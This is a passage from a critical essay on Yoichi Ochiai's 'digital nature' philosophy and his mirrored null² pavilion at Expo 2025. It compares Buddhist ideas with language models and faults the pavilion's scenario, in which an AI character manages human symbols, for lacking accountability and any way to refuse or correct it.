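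Position carries meaning in both a mandala and a latent space. A religious tradition decided the positions in a mandala, where the buddha at the centre matters most. Training produces the positions in a latent space, which has no sacred centre and too many dimensions to be shown whole in a picture. Ochiai described one of the platinum prints in the 2024 exhibition as a visualisation of a latent space, but named no model or method. For the 2025 print he photographed a thirteenth-century mandala at Daigoji. He has also compared a mandala to the mirrored structure of his own pavilion, so he does not use the comparison only for latent spaces.

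In the four paragraphs of the 2024 statement, Ochiai refers to eleven thinkers, from the monk Kūkai to Gilles Deleuze, and gives most of them a clause each, so it is not really an argument. He pairs dependent origination with quantum entanglement, but another English version, *Can Digital Nature Distill Souls into Differentiable, Resonant Code?*, pairs it with latent space. If quantum entanglement and latent space can be swapped so easily, neither pairing can be very exact.

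### Where the storehouse comparison fails

The storehouse and a language model both turn past material into new output without keeping the past as a set of records. A seed of anger in the storehouse is a tendency to become angry rather than a recording of an old quarrel. A language model likewise keeps most of what it learned as tendencies in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

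But a storehouse consciousness changes all the time. The Yogācāra philosopher Vasubandhu compared it to the current of a river, and every new experience leaves another seed. A model's weights change during training and then stay fixed until its developers train it again, so the model does both parts of Ochiai's "learning and recollection", but at different times. A visitor's conversation with the model on the rotary phone doesn't change its weights. Some systems save notes from conversations, and developers can use the conversations for later training, which is a little closer to planting seeds.

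"Collective" is also a problem. In Yogācāra, each being has its own storehouse, which connects that being's past with its future. A language model combines the writing of millions of people but doesn't continue any of their lives. Yogācāra philosophers did need some agreement between different minds, because they used the storehouse to explain why one person feels warm when another lights a fire, but each being still had its own storehouse.

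The storehouse also resembles a language model in a way that Ochiai does not develop. Yogācāra philosophers thought that the storehouse contained impurities, and Fazang criticised them for treating something so impure as ultimate reality. Language models similarly pick up prejudices and mistakes from their training texts. The Yogācāra storehouse is therefore a fairly good comparison for a model, but it gives no reason to revere one. In the same statement, Ochiai compares the intelligence of digital nature to the cosmic body of the buddha Mahāvairocana, which is much higher praise.

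### Blurred and vanished boundaries

In the images of Zhuangzi's butterfly, the jewels in Indra's net and the seeds in the storehouse, things are continuous without being the same. Zhou becomes a butterfly but is still distinct from it, each jewel reflects the rest from its own place in the net, and a seed of anger is not yet an outburst. Ochiai often claims more than continuity. In 2017 he expected that nobody would be able to tell the virtual from the material. In 2024 he wrote that phantom resonance dissolves the boundary between digital and physical, and in the December essay he wrote that the boundary between artificial and natural had already melted away.

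Dushun's wave metaphor partly supports Ochiai, because it implies that nothing has natural borders. But on that view, as with emptiness, this is true of all things at all times, so computers cannot have dissolved the borders.

Ochiai writes that matter and image melt together without a clear boundary in a 2025 work that uses a printed morpho, electromagnets and a small computer. But a boundary can be unclear without being absent, just as noon differs from midnight even though no clear boundary separates day from night.

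The 2018 exhibition title is more careful, whether or not Ochiai intended it to be. He put the sign ∽ between the scenery, the Huayan phrase and digital nature. In Japanese school geometry, the sign means that two figures are similar, so they have the same shape but may differ in size.

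## The null² pavilion and the surrender of the self

Ochiai presented these ideas in his own pavilion at Expo 2025 in Osaka. Its theme was いのちを磨く, officially "Forging Lives" but literally "polishing life". Mirrors covered the pavilion inside and out. On his portfolio page for null², Ochiai links the theme to a Japanese taste for polished surfaces that he traces back to prehistory.

### A slimy building

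In his 2025 paper on the pavilion, Ochiai explains the name as emptiness repeated twice. The name is pronounced "nurunuru", which is also the Japanese word for slimy. Pen traces it to the way the walls moved. The raised 2 suits a repeated word, because computer scientists who study strings of characters write "abab" as the square of "ab".

According to the architects, NOIZ, Ochiai wanted a building that looked like metal and moved like liquid. When they began in February 2020, they planned two storeys, a central tower and moving metal panels. The budget then shrank sharply, and in the summer of 2021 NOIZ suggested covering the outside with mirror film. Developing the film with the membrane maker Taiyo Kogyo took more than two years, and the final version reflected 98% of light.

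The finished pavilion had a steel frame of cube-shaped units with the film stretched over it. Robot arms, low-frequency loudspeakers and smaller devices made the film swell and ripple, which bent the reflections of the sky and the crowd. The floor area was only about 655 square metres. According to 日本建築総合試験所's *２０２５年日本国際博覧会 パビリオン・施設の紹介（No.3）*, a data sheet from the body that checked the design, the film had no official approval as a building material. The law allowed it only because the pavilion was temporary.

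The theatre inside had mirrors on its walls, floor and ceiling. LEDs shone up through the half-mirrored floor, so the pictures seemed to repeat endlessly above and below, much as in Fazang's halls of mirrors. Ochiai writes that the outer and inner mirrors together dissolve the boundary between subject and object. However, the reflections depended on the visitors and not the other way around.

### From the body scan to the tea room

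Before arriving, visitors received an email asking them to install two phone apps. The first, Scaniverse, scanned the visitor's body in three dimensions using Gaussian splatting, which builds a figure from a huge number of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they match the camera's pictures. The second, Mirrored Body, cloned the visitor's voice and assembled a profile from their answers and conversations.

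The result was an avatar that looked and sounded like the visitor. A large language model generated what it said, and its lips moved as it spoke. People could talk to their avatar every day before the visit, and these conversations added to the profile. They could also choose other visitors' avatars to talk to.

At the pavilion, some visitors watched the mirrored room from outside, in what Ochiai calls Installation Mode. In Dialogue Mode, visitors went inside. The system picked three of them at random, and their avatars appeared on a movable LED slab about two metres tall, where each could talk with its owner. The surrounding pictures changed to suit the chosen visitors' interests. Laser sensors tracked where everyone stood, and the artificial creatures on the screens changed in response, so the other visitors could affect the show by moving.

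Ochiai later added a "walkthrough mode" for people who had lost the admission lottery. Macnica's *Yoichi Ochiai's Expo Pavilion "null²" Announces Next Chapter*, a press release from the technology company that helped develop the avatars, puts the totals at about 600,000 visitors and 170,000 app users. Most visitors therefore probably never had an avatar, and many who did would not have seen it on the slab.

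Outside the theatre there was a timeline of human history and a tea room, which Ochiai describes as a serene place to think over the experience. The tea room had 3D-printed tea bowls, a platinum print of a mandala and a golden robot arm. The arm was a homage to the golden tea room that Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the sixteenth-century ruler, used to impress people.

### The scenario in the theatre

Ochiai called the theatre the Forest of Null. The pavilion's website sets out the story in null²'s *Explanation (Contains Spoilers)*. Its English text uses "semiotics" for language, culture and every other system of symbols. The story goes as follows:

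1. Artificial life forms drift across the ceiling and floor, as life without symbols. They come from programs like Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid turns on or off according to its neighbours. This is a good illustration of emptiness. A pattern called a glider, for example, travels across the grid although no cell moves, so it has no existence apart from the changing cells.
2. The slab, which recalls the monolith in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, stands for human self-awareness. Around it runs a timeline in powers of ten, from hunter-gatherers (10⁴) through farming, industry and information to digital nature (10⁰) and beyond. The slab then starts to move and change shape, as in Zhuangzi's transformation of things.
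3. A robot arm waves a mirrored cube called the *goshintai*, or "sacred body". In Shinto, this is an object in which a god resides, and it is often a mirror. Visitors see themselves in the cube while the Mirrored Body asks them to "relinquish the semiotics you hold". The borrowed idea is the emptiness of the self. Mushrooms, whose underground threads connect without a centre, bring in something like Indra's net.
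4. Visitors ask Digital Nature, now a character with a voice, when time was born. "When you created stories," it replies. It takes over the management of symbols from humans, and a chant calls for everyone to abandon them and return to null.
5. People grow anxious about losing their identity. Digital Nature promises to remember their "childlike heart" so that they can go on changing. This resembles the storehouse consciousness, which keeps traces of past experience.
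6. An AI version of the singer Haruo Minami's voice sings "sayonara". Minami, who died in 2001, had greeted the world with "konnichiwa" in a song for Osaka's 1970 Expo. His return is a case of what Ochiai calls phantom resonance, though here the echo is of one identifiable person.

The null² explanation lists emptiness and Zhuangzi's transformation among its sources, but neither idea involves a manager. Someone who came to see money and reputation as empty might care less about them, but would not need to hand them over to anyone. Nāgārjuna taught that people cannot reach the ultimate truth without relying on ordinary language, so he had no reason to abolish symbols. The scenario doesn't really abolish them either, because Digital Nature still manages them.

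The promise to remember a childlike heart conflicts with emptiness more directly. If people have no fixed core, there is no unchanging heart for a computer to keep. In Yogācāra, the storehouse is part of the being whose past it preserves, whereas in the theatre people have to trust a separate party with their memories.

The timeline makes the handover look inevitable. Ochiai writes that its logarithmic scale lets visitors grasp how history is speeding up, but some of that acceleration comes from the scale itself. Each step covers a tenth of the time of the step before, so if someone picks one landmark per step, the landmarks will get closer together in time towards the present.

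The request to give up symbols comes from the Mirrored Body. For the three chosen visitors, the Mirrored Body has their own face and voice, although its part in the story follows a scenario others prepared in advance. Someone who would hesitate to give a company control of their name and records might be less careful with a copy of themselves.

### What is left for people to do?

Ochiai described a larger human role in a diagram for his August 2025 interview with TIAR. In the diagram, people now work with machines to make things, but in the era of digital nature, machines carry out designs by themselves and humans select from the results.

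Selecting can be a real responsibility, but that depends on what the person can judge. Someone choosing among four house plans can reject the one with a dark kitchen. If all four have the same weak beam, choosing won't protect them unless they can read structural drawings or pay someone who can. Selecting also requires symbols, such as prices, measurements and reasons, so a visitor who had really given them up could not do the job in the diagram.

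In the December 2025 essay, Ochiai discusses the Matagi, traditional hunters in the mountains of northern Japan after whom he named his 2026 book *マタギドライヴ* ("Matagi Drive"). He describes them as members of a farming society who have their own words and beliefs when they hunt in the winter mountains, and who live there as one with the forest. He says his own approach to the new culture of digital nature, in which creators, audiences and computers mix, is like hunting and gathering.

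A hunter has a fuller role than someone choosing from a list. Hunters decide where to look, need to know the forest, and may come back with something nobody offered them. But the Matagi don't fit the scenario in the theatre. They take on extra words when they enter the mountains, whereas visitors to the Forest of Null give words up. The Matagi also go home to the village afterwards, but the scenario has no scene in which people get their symbols back.

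The essay ends with a gentler picture of people turning to a computer as casually as they eat a sweet, drink tea or hum a song. This way of living is attractive as long as someone still keeps important records, such as bank balances and medical records, correct.

Ochiai leaves that part out. Suppose Digital Nature manages everyone's names and wrongly lists a living man as dead, and his bank closes his account. He needs some way to prove who he is and an office with a duty to correct the mistake. Ochiai's scenario includes no such office and identifies no one accountable for the error. It also doesn't explain how one person could refuse the handover or how a society could reverse it. People who had abandoned all symbols could not refuse or complain, because both require words.

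In the essay, Ochiai calls digital nature an unavoidable future, and he built the pavilion for an Expo about designing future society. He could reply that the scenario is a ritual and that a farewell song doesn't need an appeals procedure, but that would be a good answer if he presented digital nature only as a story.

### Did it change anyone?

According to the null² concept page, visitors "will gain new self-awareness and perspectives on life". Ochiai's paper has no evidence for this. He writes that measuring visitors' experience and behaviour, particularly with the app, was outside its scope, and he leaves it to future research. No such study seems to have followed.

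The pavilion would have suited an experiment because the system chose three visitors at random. Researchers could have questioned everyone who brought an avatar, before the visit and some months later, and compared the three with the rest. They could also have compared people who got in through the admission lottery with those who didn't.

There is much better evidence that people liked the pavilion. The design magazine Casa BRUTUS ranked it first among the Expo's pavilions, and it won an architecture prize with 13,750 public votes. Another 15,821 people gave about 281.5 million yen to a crowdfunding campaign for its move, or nearly 18,000 yen each. (Pen reported 2 billion yen after three weeks, probably a slip for 200 million.)

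Descriptions of the experience are less informative. Pen reported that visitors lost all sense of time. In Happyell's *It Is Not a Relocation of null²*, a fan who went to the Expo more than a hundred times remembers feeling as though every boundary were dissolving. Ochiai describes the pavilion in almost the same words, so it is hard to separate the effect of the room from that of the publicity. Neither account shows a lasting change in how anyone thought about themselves.

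### Rebirth in Yokohama

On the last day of the Expo, Ochiai and his team held a funeral for the pavilion. Casa BRUTUS described a crowd so dense that people could not move. *万博閉幕から1年、落合陽一プロデュース「null²ⁿ」が10月14日開業へ* (Yoshioka, 2026) reports that the pavilion was demolished after the Expo closed.

Its permanent successor is null²ⁿ, in a shopping centre at the foot of Yokohama's Landmark Tower. The organisers set its opening for 14 October 2026, and by November Casa BRUTUS was presenting it as null² reborn. It has five areas, including two LED theatres, and a visit takes about an hour. Another work, null⁴, has four rotating mirrored buildings and is due at Yokohama's horticultural expo from March to September 2027.

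Macnica connects the four buildings with the tetralemma. When the Happyell writer asked about the number, Ochiai answered that null⁴ is null² squared, then added that four is useful in logic and that Japan has four seasons. As with his other names, the wordplay seems at least as important as the doctrine.

Sustainable Pavilion 2025 announced the October opening of null²ⁿ in the press release *横浜グリーンエクスポの前哨戦！ 大阪・関西万博「null²」の次章、常設ミュージアムシアター「null²ⁿ（ﾇﾙﾇﾙネクサス）」10月14日グランドオープン決定！* (2026). In it, Ochiai writes that null² let go of its mass when the Expo closed and became memory and images through 物化, Zhuangzi's idea of transformation, and that it gains mass again in Yokohama.

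The avatars also lasted longer than the building, and people who made one in Osaka can meet it again in Yokohama. Sustainable Pavilion 2025, the company that runs null²ⁿ and develops Mirrored Body, calls the app an "ultimate ID platform" and wants to standardise it for general use, while Ochiai's paper derives the app from the Buddhist denial of a fixed self. The two descriptions are compatible, because a passport also works for a person without a fixed self, but this reasoning brings the app no closer to emptiness than a passport is.

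### The warning about techno-occultism

In their November 2025 survey of digital nature, Ochiai and Shimizu warn against "techno-occultism", in which people revere advanced computing as an oracle or an all-powerful force. They think an air of magic can hide the servers, data labour and corporate interests behind a system. They recommend media literacy, transparent methods and criticism as safeguards. They also warn that businesses can use spirituality for "profitable spectacle", and report fears that AI-run management of nature would exclude local knowledge.

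The pavilion came very close to the first danger. Visitors asked a computer character about the origin of time, and it answered with a riddle and later comforted them. Ochiai might say that staging an oracle makes people think about oracles. But nobody in the scenario doubts Digital Nature or catches it in a mistake, and the scenario ends with humanity in Digital Nature's "perpetual embrace".

Ochiai did better on transparency. He published the plot and described the sensors, mirrors and motors, and in November 2025 the University of Tsukuba released the code for the avatar technology. His paper doesn't identify the language model, where it ran, or the people whose work went into training it. He also credits blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter secretly, with preventing misuse of the avatar data. A blockchain can reveal changes to a record, but it can't stop someone with a copy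 of a cloned voice from using it.

The corporate interests are public. The July 2026 press release names Macnica, which deals in semiconductors and cybersecurity, and Mitsubishi Estate, which operates the tower and hopes that null²ⁿ will bring more people to the shopping centre. It also announces ticket sales and a call for sponsors for null⁴, whose theme is that people inherit karma, not form. On his portfolio page, Ochiai calls an artist's creation of a pavilion a social sculpture "beyond nations and corporations". That description is hard to accept for null², since the Expo association owned the building and two companies developed its avatars.

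Charging for entry doesn't make the Buddhist ideas insincere, and many temples sell tickets too. The more serious problem is that the published scenario gives the companies' role to "Digital Nature". A visitor who wants an avatar corrected or deleted has to deal with a company, which has directors and legal duties, but the scenario doesn't mention that company.
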